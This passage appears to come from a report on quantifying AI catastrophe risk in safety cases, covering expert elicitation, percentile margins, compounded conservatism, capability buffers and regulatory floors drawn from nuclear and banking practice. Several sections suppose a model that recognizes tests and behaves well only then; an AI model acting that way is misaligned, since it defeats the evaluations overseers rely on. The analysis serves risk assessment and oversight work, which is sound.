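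Average confidence across hazards can hide a gap in the evidence. Suppose a safety case gives equal weight to 21 hazards, and the developer has 99% confidence that it has dealt with 20 of them but no evidence about the remaining one. The average is still about 94%, even though the remaining hazard might be the one that causes deaths.

Graydon and Holloway complain more broadly that supporters usually offered a single worked example, which can't show that a method is reliable. They found one experiment, in which 31 master's students assessed short arguments on a five-point scale. When students assessed the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point, and the method's predictions were off by about as much. But the researchers had used the students' answers both to set up the method and to test it. For another method, the evidence was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety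 experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. None of this evidence shows that a system with 99% calculated confidence is safe 99% of the time.

Many practitioners share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one a positive view.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not apply to their method. They calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument complete and sound, so reviewers should already have stopped a case that lacks evidence about a hazard. They add that vague words can also mislead. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure.

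The reply is reasonable, but it relies on the earlier review to catch the gap. That doesn't protect a regulator who sees only the final percentage. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby had also warned that the absolute values from their earlier method meant little and were mainly useful for comparing arguments. Such comparisons can help a developer decide which doubt to work on next, but they can't supply x in the worst-case formula, which is an absolute value.

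Barrett and colleagues suggest making the inputs more consistent by having language models act as an expert panel. Others could then repeat the process and inspect the reasoning, but repeating it would not show that the answers were right.

### When the doubt is itself a guess

An analyst who can't measure x can still ask how small it would have to be. If the acceptance threshold is t, the case passes when

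x ≤ (t − y)/(c − y).

Suppose the risk threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the safety case claims a risk of one in a million. The probability that the argument is wrong can then be at most about 1 in 10,000 if nothing limits the risk in that case. If the risk in that case is capped at 1 in 100, the probability can be almost 1%. Reviewers then only have to judge whether the probability is below that level, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

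Ord and colleagues used similar reasoning for the Large Hadron Collider. For illustration, they assumed that up to 1,000 expected deaths would be acceptable and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. Under those assumptions, the chance of the collider destroying the Earth if the argument was flawed had to be below 0.15%. They found no argument for a figure that low and concluded that the safety report needed more work.

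The method for correcting the report's figure could also be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that analysts should accept the report's one in a billion, and a 10% chance that they should use the corrected figure of one in a million. The weighted average is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

A more serious objection is that the worst case is unrealistic, since few people who doubt a safety case think that failure is certain if the case is wrong. Bishop and colleagues themselves call their formula too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior beliefs alone. The same reasoning, taken far enough, could forbid almost anything, because no one can completely rule out that an ordinary action will cause a disaster. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely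 to do so. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. These replies are good reasons to take the doubt seriously, but not to set c to 1 in every case.

Bishop and colleagues soften the worst case by adding evidence from use. A system that works even once can't be certain to fail every time, so the doubtful cases can no longer sit at a failure probability of 1. The analyst looks for the value that now makes the estimate worst. It has to be low enough for the system to have plausibly passed its tests, yet high enough to raise the average. For an expert with 99% confidence in a failure probability of at most 0.0005, the results are:

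| Uses without a failure | Failure probability the expert can safely claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0030 |
| 50 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 |

If an expert is 99% confident that the chance of failure per trial is at most one in a million, the same method gives a figure of about two in a million after only 3,700 failure-free trials. The 3/n rule would need 1.5 million such trials to reach that figure. The difference comes entirely from the expert's initial confidence, so a reviewer has to ask what justified it.

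However many tests the system passes, this estimate never falls below the expert's original figure. To get a lower estimate, the expert needs another starting belief, such as some chance that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in its intended setting. With a 90% chance of perfection, the estimate in the table's last row falls to 0.00003. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues studied how failure-free use should change this belief in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*. They limited the approach to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect". That might include a small program that cuts off a model's network access, but is very unlikely to include the model itself.

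Like any other run of clean tests, this evidence can't reduce the doubt about whether the model recognizes tests and behaves well only in those. Suppose that possibility makes up a tenth of the expert's 1% doubt. Without a cap on the harm such a model could do, the supported risk stays at about 1 in 1,000, even after a billion clean tests.

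## Reporting a percentile or a margin in place of the best estimate

Even a sound risk model yields a distribution of possible risks when its inputs are uncertain. To add a percentile margin, an analyst reports a high percentile of this distribution, such as the 95th, instead of the best estimate. The protection this margin gives depends on who supplied the distribution and how far its tail extends.

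### Asking experts for a distribution

Experts supply most of the distributions in AI risk models because developers have few failure records. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), asking experts for estimates may be necessary for rare, severe risks, but the limits of this method have not been studied enough.

In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, uses a variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Choosing this confidence level themselves should make them less overconfident.

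Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack:

1. They broke the yearly damage from each kind of attack into the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success.
2. They estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, mostly from past incidents, and an expert reviewed the results.
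3. They asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking tasks up to a given difficulty.
4. They fitted a curve to each answer.
5. They picked an expert at random, drew one value per factor from that expert's curves, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, gave a distribution of yearly damage.

The fourth step matters because experts tend to give the value they consider most likely, which can be far below the mean. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues used a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. If an expert gives a minimum of 10 groups, a most likely value of 20 and a maximum of 200, the mean is about 48. Using only the most likely value would understate the expected number of groups by more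 than half.

The process is slow and requires a lot of work from experts. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues approached, nine took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to give up to 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

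### How far the experts disagreed

An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's should usually be less certain of it. Murray and colleagues tested whether experts did this by comparing the width of each expert's ranges with how far the expert's estimates were from the group average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts barely allowed for the disagreement. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

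The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. Their distribution of total risk was so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile.

The simulated experts were much less uncertain than the human experts. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. A developer that took a 95th percentile from a simulated panel could therefore report a lower figure than the human experts' best estimate. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a way to check the calibration of simulated panels against cyber benchmarks, but good calibration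 on those benchmarks would not establish that the panels' estimates of rare catastrophes are reliable.

The AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The other reason is that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowered the mean. An overconfident expert can thus reduce the estimated risk without changing the best guess.

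Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also acknowledge that the experts described their uncertainty about average damage, and that few people can judge intuitively how much rare, enormous attacks add to an average. The fitted curves also have a maximum, which limits the damage any simulated attack can do. Murray and colleagues suggest modeling the tail separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study whose answers were closer to this form. Its 272 experts estimated how likely different severities of harm were over five years, with between 34 and 163 of them assessing each type of risk.

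### How much one small probability can matter

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, studied self-spreading malware that destroys or encrypts data. They surveyed eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The last column below applies if AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the powerful exploits such worms need.

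| Group | Expected yearly damage without further AI progress (90% interval) | Chance of a $10 billion attack in 2026 with much better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | $2.4 billion ($0.47 to $12 billion) | 41% |
| Superforecasters | $0.99 billion ($0.11 to $7.8 billion) | 15% |

Halstead and Righetti assumed that such an attack would cost $10 to $100 billion and combined this with the respondents' probabilities to calculate the damage figures. The intervals therefore leave out attacks that would cost more than $100 billion.

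In a separate question, respondents assigned probabilities to much larger losses. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of total damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in 2026. Using the middle of that range, this answer alone adds about $5 billion to the expected damage, several times the roughly $1 billion a year estimated from past attacks. An answer of 0.01% would have added about $0.5 billion, and few people have experience that would help them tell these two probabilities apart.

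Expected damage based on these answers was about ten times the historical figure, and Halstead and Righetti find that implausible. They may be right, but their 17 years of records can't show whether they are, because an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year has a 98% chance of not happening in that time.

Experts can also be wrong about how soon a risk will arise. The median expert expected AI to provide this level of help in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos is much better at writing exploits than earlier models.

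*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the field's obstacles. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It concludes that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the survey's sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

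### When the mean exceeds the 95th percentile

Analysts often describe an uncertain risk with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. It suits quantities that are the product of many factors. If the 95th percentile is k times the median, then

σ = ln k / 1.645, and mean = median × exp(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The table applies these formulas to a median risk of 1 in 1,000,000 per year:

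| 95th percentile relative to the median | 95th percentile | Mean relative to the median | Mean | Percentile at which the mean lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 in 100,000 | 2.7 times | About 1 in 375,000 | 76th |
| 100 times | 1 in 10,000 | 50 times | About 1 in 20,000 | 92nd |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 | About 6,800 times | About 1 in 150 | 98th |

In the first two rows, a developer who reports the 95th percentile reports a figure higher than the mean. In the third row, the mean is almost seven times the 95th percentile. The two are equal when σ is 2 × 1.645, where the 95th percentile is about 220 times the median.

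Once the mean exceeds the 95th percentile, a rule that uses that percentile is no longer conservative for a decision based on expected harm. Switching to the 99th percentile doesn't solve the problem, because the mean exceeds that too if the distribution is wide enough.

The third row needs a correction if the figure is a probability, because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit and a probability can't exceed 1. Counting every value above 1 as 1 reduces the mean to about 1 in 580. The mean is still above the 95th percentile, but the crossing point for this median rises from about 220 to about 270. A rate, such as the expected number of attacks per year, needs no correction.

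Such wide distributions are plausible in AI risk models. Six independent factors, each with a 95th percentile ten times its median, are enough to put the mean of their product above its 95th percentile. A developer can avoid the problem by calculating both figures and comparing the higher one with the acceptance threshold. The mean depends heavily on the shape of a tail that nobody has observed, so reviewers should also see how much it changes with a different distribution.

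### Do means mislead?

Bates takes the opposite view in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund contest, arguing that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He asked 42 people about six steps that could lead to an out-of-control AI permanently disempowering humanity. Multiplying their average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. After accounting for the uncertainty in each step, he put his best estimate at about 1.6% and found it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%.

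The reason is that every step has to happen. If any one of them is very unlikely, so is the catastrophe. Take a simpler case with three steps, where the probability of each is equally likely to be 80% or 2%, independently of the others:

| Steps with a probability of 80% | Confidence in this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 1.28% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 0.032% |
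| 0 | 12.5% | 0.0008% |

There is a seven in eight chance that the risk is below 1.3%, but its mean is 6.9%, almost all of which comes from the first row.

Both figures are correct, and one can reasonably say that the risk is probably low. But a developer deciding whether to deploy the system today faces a 6.9% chance of catastrophe, because it doesn't know which row applies. The expected number of deaths is also proportional to the mean, so using 1.3% would understate expected deaths by a factor of more than five.

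Bates's argument is stronger as advice about research. He recommends spending more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. In the example, a perfect test for whether the first row applies would let the developer stop if it does. This would cut the overall chance of catastrophe from 6.9% to about 0.5%, but the developer can't claim that reduction until such a test exists.

His result also assumes that a catastrophe requires every step in a fixed chain. It is weaker if there are several routes to catastrophe or if the steps tend to be likely or unlikely together. Bates doesn't consider 1.6% negligible. He says he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to save a stranger if the operation carried that chance of killing him.

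### The nuclear 95/95 criterion

Nuclear engineers have a standard way to use a high percentile. US rules limit the temperature of a reactor's fuel cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, to 2,200°F in a loss-of-coolant accident. Engineers simulate the accident many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Under the 95/95 criterion, they must show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases stay within the limit.

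A formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941 gives the number of runs. As with a run of clean tests, the chance that all n runs fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^n, and this has to be at most 5%:

0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n = 59.

If all 59 runs stay below 2,200°F, the reactor meets the criterion for that limit. The formula works for any continuous distribution, so the engineers don't have to assume the results are lognormal.

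The first 95% figure is the share of cases within the limit, and the second allows for an unlucky sample of runs. Running the simulation 100,000 times would almost eliminate the sampling uncertainty, but up to 5% of cases could still exceed the limit. Engineers would need 2,995 runs to show with the same 95% confidence that 99.9% of cases stay within it.

The criterion also doesn't limit how bad the remaining cases are. Reactor regulators can tolerate this partly because the simulation starts with a rare accident. If such an accident happens once in 10,000 years and 5% of cases exceed the limit, the limit is exceeded about once in 200,000 years.

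An AI developer might instead claim 95% confidence that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000,000. This leaves a 5% chance that the risk is at least that high, and that chance isn't multiplied by the small probability of a separate rare event. If the risk in those cases is 1 in 100, they alone add 1 in 2,000 to the overall risk. Like any percentile, the figure also depends on the model behind the simulation being right.

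### Multiplying cautious figures

An analyst who wants a cautious result may choose a cautious value for every input. When the inputs are independent, the result is far more extreme than any of them. In the table below, each factor is lognormal with a 95th percentile ten times its median, and all multiples are relative to the median of the product.

| Number of factors | Product of their 95th percentiles | Actual 95th percentile of the product | Percentile that the first figure reaches |
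|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times | 95th |
| 2 | 100 times | 26 times | 99th |
| 4 | 10,000 times | 100 times | 99.95th |
| 6 | 1,000,000 times | About 280 times | 99.997th |

By multiplying the 95th percentiles of four independent factors, the analyst overstates the 95th percentile of their product a hundredfold, because the factors will rarely all be high at once. The logarithm of the analyst's figure grows in proportion to the number of factors, whereas the spread of the true distribution, on a log scale, grows only with the square root of that number.

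Alison Cullen's *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1994) compared estimates based on cautious inputs with the full distribution of the result. Kenneth Bogen's *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (1994) showed that how much cautious inputs inflate the result depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainty and the percentile the analyst chooses for each.

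When a safety case reports a very cautious figure, the amount of caution depends on how the developer divides the attack into steps, which is an arbitrary choice. Splitting one step into two would raise the reported risk, even though the evidence and the attack are the same. Reviewers who see only the final figure can't tell whether it is a 95th or a 99.95th percentile.

The remedy is to keep the full distribution for each input, combine the distributions by simulation, and apply the margin once, to the result. Worst-case values are still useful for factors that have no distribution.

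Simulation can make the result too low if it treats related factors as independent. If the logarithms of the four factors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the 95th percentile is about 1,450 times the median, rather than the 100 times calculated under independence. If they rise and fall together perfectly, it is 10,000 times the median, which is the same result as multiplying the 95th percentiles. Murray and colleagues preserved some of this dependence by drawing all the factors in each simulation from the same expert, so that a pessimist's high estimates stayed together. An analyst who can't estimate the correlations should at least report the result for a low and a high correlation.

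### Leaving a margin on capability

A developer whose policy uses capability thresholds can leave a margin by acting before its model reaches the dangerous level, which doesn't require calculating any probability. The margin has to cover capabilities the testers failed to elicit and how much the model could improve before the next test.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can solve hacking challenges that take an expert 40 hours. The developer expects the length of the challenges its models can solve to double every four months, and thinks weak testing might understate that length by half. If it tests every six months, the length could grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. To allow for both growth and weak testing, the developer should act when the measured length reaches 40/(2.8 × 2), or about seven hours. With monthly tests, it could wait until about 17 hours. More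 frequent testing reduces the allowance needed for growth but not the allowance for weak testing.

Uncertainty about which capability level is dangerous calls for a further margin. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Some companies treat an extra $100 billion in damage as a reason for stronger safeguards. To cause that much, AI would have to increase cybercrime by 20% if the central estimate is right, by 100% if the low figure is right, and by only 10% if the high figure is right. A cautious developer should therefore use the high figure to set the capability threshold. GovAI adds that the data are too incomplete to detect such increases directly, so experience may not reveal that the threshold was too high.

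Developers' early policies had numerical buffers. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for testing at least once per fourfold increase in effective compute. Its target was a buffer of sixfold growth in effective compute between the warning level and the dangerous level. If a model fell just short of the warning level, fourfold growth before the next test would leave a factor of only 1.5 to cover everything else, including weak testing. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

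A buffer in compute is easy to check, but it leaves out gains from better tools and prompts. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its fixed buffer with informal forecasts of how much scores would rise from further training and better testing before the next full assessment. Its February 2026 policy relies on risk reports instead. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists no cyber threshold for that policy in its comparison, although an earlier version of the policy had described the level of cyber capability that concerned the company.

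Other developers now add protection when they can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. This approach accounts for weak testing, but it has no fixed size, and neither does the "appropriate" margin in the EU's Code of Practice. A reviewer can make either approach easier to check by asking for the expected growth before the next test and the largest error found in earlier tests, in the same units as the threshold.

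## Setting a floor under the estimate and requirements that ignore it

Even a high percentile can be a tiny number if the experts who supplied the distribution are overconfident. A floor limits how small the reported figure can be:

reported risk = max(model output, floor).

Regulators in several industries set floors under risk estimates, more often for one part of a calculation than for the total. They also set deterministic requirements, which are safeguards or test results that a company must provide regardless of the estimated probability of an accident.

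### Floors that regulators already use

Suppose an accident at a nuclear plant becomes serious only if the operators fail at three separate tasks, and an analyst gives each failure a probability of 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the three probabilities gives one in a billion. But a single unexpected event could make the operators fail at all three tasks.

*Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues, 2005) is guidance written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It suggests a floor of about 1 in 100,000 for the combined probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence, because analysts can't rule out shared causes that they don't usually model, such as a heart attack.

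The floor also keeps important accident sequences in the results. Risk software drops any sequence whose frequency falls below a cut-off, so an unrealistically low estimate of human error can remove a sequence that should have been included.

The guidance allows lower figures if the analyst can justify them. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) suggests that the floor may have been meant to prompt analysts to look for overlooked links between errors, but reports that many people have treated it as absolute.

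The Electric Power Research Institute proposed floors that depend on the situation. For a simple task, EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) gives three values:

- 1 in 10,000 if time is short or something could distract the operators
- 1 in 100,000 if the task is familiar and the operators have time to correct mistakes
- 1 in 1,000,000 if they also have ample time and many signs that they need to act, so that failure is "almost inconceivable".

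Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits the reliability that operators can claim for a plant's software. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) assumes by default that a system fails about 3 in every 10 times it is needed. To claim a lower figure, operators must show that the developers followed high standards and that an independent team checked the result. Even then, ONR considers 1 in 10,000 the lowest failure rate that current techniques can justify for a single system.

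The table shows these floors beside others from engineering and banking. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic safety systems, and the Basel Committee sets international standards for banks.

| What the floor applies to | Lowest figure allowed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Combined human errors in one accident sequence (US nuclear guidance) | About 1 in 100,000, unless justified | Analysts can't rule out unmodeled shared causes |
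| One computer-based safety system (UK nuclear guidance) | 1 in 10,000 per demand | Current techniques can't justify a better claim |
| Common-cause failure of backup equipment (UK nuclear guidance) | Generally 1 in 100,000 per demand | Data and methods can't support a better claim, even for a simple system |
| One electronic safety system (IEC 61508) | 1 in 100,000 per demand, or 1 in 1,000,000,000 per hour in continuous use | This is the limit of what complex systems can currently achieve |
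| Earthquake that a US reactor must withstand | Ground acceleration of 0.1 g, a tenth of gravity | The minimum applies even where the estimated hazard is lower |
| Yearly chance that a company defaults on a bank loan (Basel) | 0.05% | Banks' own models need a minimum level of caution |
| Risk-weighted assets from a bank's own models (Basel) | 72.5% of the result from the standard method | Results should be comparable, and models should not cut capital too far |

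In the last row, regulators weight a bank's assets by risk to decide how much capital it needs. If the bank's own models give a total of $50 billion and the standard method gives $100 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. Unlike a fixed probability, this floor rises and falls with the bank's business. But it requires a standard method, which AI developers don't yet have.

### Choosing a floor for AI

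The EU Code of Practice, SB 53 and METR's template don't set a floor under risk estimates. Neither they nor most developers' policies require a numerical probability, so there would often be no number to apply a floor to. A regulator that wanted a floor would first have to require a numerical estimate, and could then choose the floor's value in one of three ways.

One way to set a floor is to use the record of failed arguments. Suppose a safety argument has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and a flawed argument leaves a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. The floor would be 1 in 100,000. That is 100 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative example, so no developer could meet that limit with such an argument alone. To lower the floor to that limit, a developer would need independent evidence that the risk stays below 1 in 10,000 even if the main argument is wrong.

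A regulator could instead set the floor at the lowest failure rate that tests can realistically support. ONR expects most software claims to hold with 95 to 99% confidence. By the rule for failure-free trials, supporting a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands at 95% confidence and about 46,000 at 99%. AI developers could run that many tests of a filter or a monitor.

This approach doesn't work for the yearly probability of a catastrophe, because the floor would be high enough to stop every deployment. The public has used ChatGPT for about four years without an AI catastrophe, and by the same rule, that record only shows that the rate is below about 0.75 a year.

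The last option is to choose a floor by decree, as nuclear engineers have largely done. EPRI acknowledges that none of the earlier approaches it reviewed rests on objective evidence. Presley and colleagues say that floors of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 have no particular technical basis but are convenient because they match common decision thresholds. Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *Statistical evidence of minimum human error probability for an emergency event*, have looked for a firmer basis in records of simulated emergencies.

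For AI, floors based on test evidence make the most sense for individual safeguards, where developers can collect enough data. Any floor on the total risk estimate would rest mostly on judgment, and a regulator should say so.

### When a floor changes a decision

Nobody can check a claim that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance per year. If one developer reports that figure and another reports one in ten million, the difference may come only from the number of steps in their models. NRC guidance warns against multiplying four cautious values of 0.1 to get 1 in 10,000 without checking whether the errors are linked. With a floor of 1 in 100,000, both developers would report the same figure, and neither could lower it by adding steps.

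A floor on the total risk estimate does not change whether a system passes if the floor is below the acceptance threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the floor is 1 in 100,000. A system with a calculated risk of 1 in a billion passes with or without the floor, and one with a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000 fails either way. If the regulator set the floor above the threshold, every system would fail.

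A floor on each system's total risk estimate matters when someone adds up the estimates for many systems. Fifty systems estimated at one in a billion each have a combined risk of about 1 in 20 million, but raising each estimate to a floor of 1 in 100,000 makes the combined figure 1 in 2,000. The floor also matters when a requirement grows with the estimate, as a bank's capital requirement does.

A floor on one factor can change the result for a single system. Take the earlier example of 20 attempted attacks a year, in which the model can help 10% of the time and its help leads to harm 5% of the time. The developer has three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, and treats them as independent:

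| Lowest failure probability the developer may claim for all safeguards together | Calculation | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20 × 0.10 × 0.000001 × 0.05 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 × 0.10 × 0.001 × 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |

With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, this system fails only because of the floor. ONR sets a similar limit on the combined credit for minor computer systems that are each credited with reducing the risk a little. Their combined failure probability normally can't be claimed to be lower than about 1 in 10, because inspectors find it hard to tell whether one software fault could affect them all. AI safeguards have the same problem, so a limit on their combined credit is probably the most useful floor for an AI safety case.

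### Arguments against floors

The most obvious objection to a floor is that its value is arbitrary, and a floor makes reports comparable only if everyone uses the same one. When EPRI surveyed utilities, three of the seven respondents applied no floor to the probability of combined human errors. The other four used floors between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2,000,000.

Developers also get no credit for improvements below the floor. If the floor is 1 in 100,000, a new safeguard that cuts the calculated risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 does not change the reported figure. A developer that cares only about the reported figure has no reason to pay for it.

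Floors can also hide which risks are larger. Presley and colleagues give the example of an accident in which operators have two or three chances to recover and another in which they have four or five. If the estimates for both fall below the floor, the accidents look equally dangerous, and the plant may focus its training on the wrong one. EPRI adds that a floor doesn't show what to fix, because it stands for causes that nobody has identified.

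According to EPRI, applying the floor of 1 in 100,000 in the NRC's inspection program moved some findings from very low risk to "white", a more serious category. At plants with many backup systems, floors could become one of the largest contributors to the calculated risk.

One way to preserve the ranking is to add an allowance to the estimate instead of taking the maximum. EPRI describes a method, MERMOS, that adds up the probabilities of the failures analysts have identified and then adds between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for those they have missed. With an allowance of 5 in 100,000, calculated risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 become 6 and 5.1 in 100,000. The difference is small, but reviewers can still see which risk is larger. The allowance also affects the decision, because a system needs a calculated risk below 5 in 100,000 to meet a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

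### The adding-up problem

Floors cause the most trouble when analysts apply them to many scenarios and then add the results. Suppose a safety case covers 200 scenarios, each with a calculated risk of one in a billion per year, and the acceptance threshold for the total is 1 in 10,000. The result depends on where the analyst applies a floor of one in a million:

| Where the floor applies | Total risk per year | Result |
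|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.0000002 (1 in 5,000,000) | Passes |
| Each of the 200 scenarios | 0.0002 (1 in 5,000) | Fails |
| Each of 10 groups of 20 scenarios | 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) | Passes |
| The total | 0.000001 (1 in 1,000,000) | Passes |

Without a floor, the system's estimated risk is 500 times below the threshold. With a floor on each scenario, the estimate is twice the threshold, although nothing about the system has changed. The developer could pass by merging its 200 scenarios into 50, which would lower the total to 0.00005. A floor on each scenario would reward developers for examining dangers in less detail.

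Presley and colleagues explain why such totals can be wrong. In their example, two accident sequences start with the same event and share two of three human errors. If each gets a floor of 1 in 100,000, the combined chance in the model is 2 in 100,000. But if the floor represents the chance of a crew member having a heart attack, that one event would cause both failures, and the correct figure is 1 in 100,000.

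Adding the floors makes sense only if they represent separate causes. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could undermine the evidence for all 200 scenarios, so the total should include the allowance for that possibility only once. An overlooked way around one filter might affect only a few scenarios and need its own allowance. The developer has to state which of these a floor of one in a million covers before anyone can add the figures correctly.

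### Making floors less arbitrary

EPRI recommends applying the floor to a whole safety function, such as removing heat from the reactor, no matter how many separate errors the analyst uses to model it. An AI developer could similarly apply one floor to each kind of harm, or to all the safeguards against it taken together. Splitting a scenario would then not change the floor.

Presley and colleagues also keep the floor out of the main estimate. Their procedure has four steps:

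1. Calculate the risk with the best available model and no floor.
2. Repeat the calculation with the floor. If the result still meets the acceptance criteria, record it and stop.
3. If it doesn't, find the scenarios that caused the increase and check that they are realistic.
4. Describe how each of those accidents would unfold and what would stop it, then decide whether to accept the original estimate or add protection.

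A decision-maker sees both figures, and the ranking in the original model does not change. However, the floor is no longer a firm limit, only a reason for further analysis. That may suit a nuclear plant with tested procedures and experienced inspectors. An AI developer could argue persuasively that almost any scenario will not happen, so someone outside the company should approve the decision in the fourth step.

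EPRI also suggests working backward as a check. Analysts raise the uncertain probability until the decision changes, then ask whether a value that high is plausible. For example, if an AI system would fail only when its safeguards let through more than 1 in 50 dangerous requests, reviewers don't need to agree on an exact floor to discuss whether that could happen.

A regulator that sets a floor also needs a way to lower it. ONR accepts that advances in software engineering could justify a claim below 1 in 10,000, and would assess such a case. Presley and colleagues note that some analysts lower the floor to 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 10,000,000 or even zero for combinations of errors that they judge negligible. If a regulator specifies in advance what evidence would lower the floor, developers have a reason to collect it, whereas a vague exception such as "unless otherwise justified" encourages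 them to argue for an exemption instead.

### Requirements that apply whatever the probability

With a floor, the decision still depends on a calculated number. By contrast, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes deterministic regulations as those that assess safety without regard to an event's probability.

Reactor engineers start with a short list of severe but credible accidents, called design-basis accidents. They must show that the plant would stay within fixed limits in each one, under pessimistic assumptions. For a sudden break in the reactor's cooling system, one limit is that the fuel cladding must not exceed 2,200°F. Under the single-failure criterion, the engineers also assume that the worst single failure in the safety equipment happens at the same time. The emergency cooling must still prevent core damage,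 however unlikely that combination is.

The result is a pass or a fail, so it is easier to check than a probability of one in a million. But a plant that passes is safe only against the accidents on the list. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a series of equipment failures and human errors, and Touzet and colleagues observe that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict such combinations. The tsunami at Fukushima also caused far more than a single failure.

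Probability also affects which hazards are analysed. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, analysts may exclude a hazard if they can show that it would occur less than once in ten million years. If their tail-risk estimate is too low, they could therefore exclude a hazard before anyone checks whether the plant could survive it.

### The US Navy's SUBSAFE program

The US Navy started SUBSAFE after the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The program is meant to ensure that a submarine's hull stays watertight and that the crew can recover from flooding. A submarine that lacks the required evidence can't be certified, however capable its builders are.

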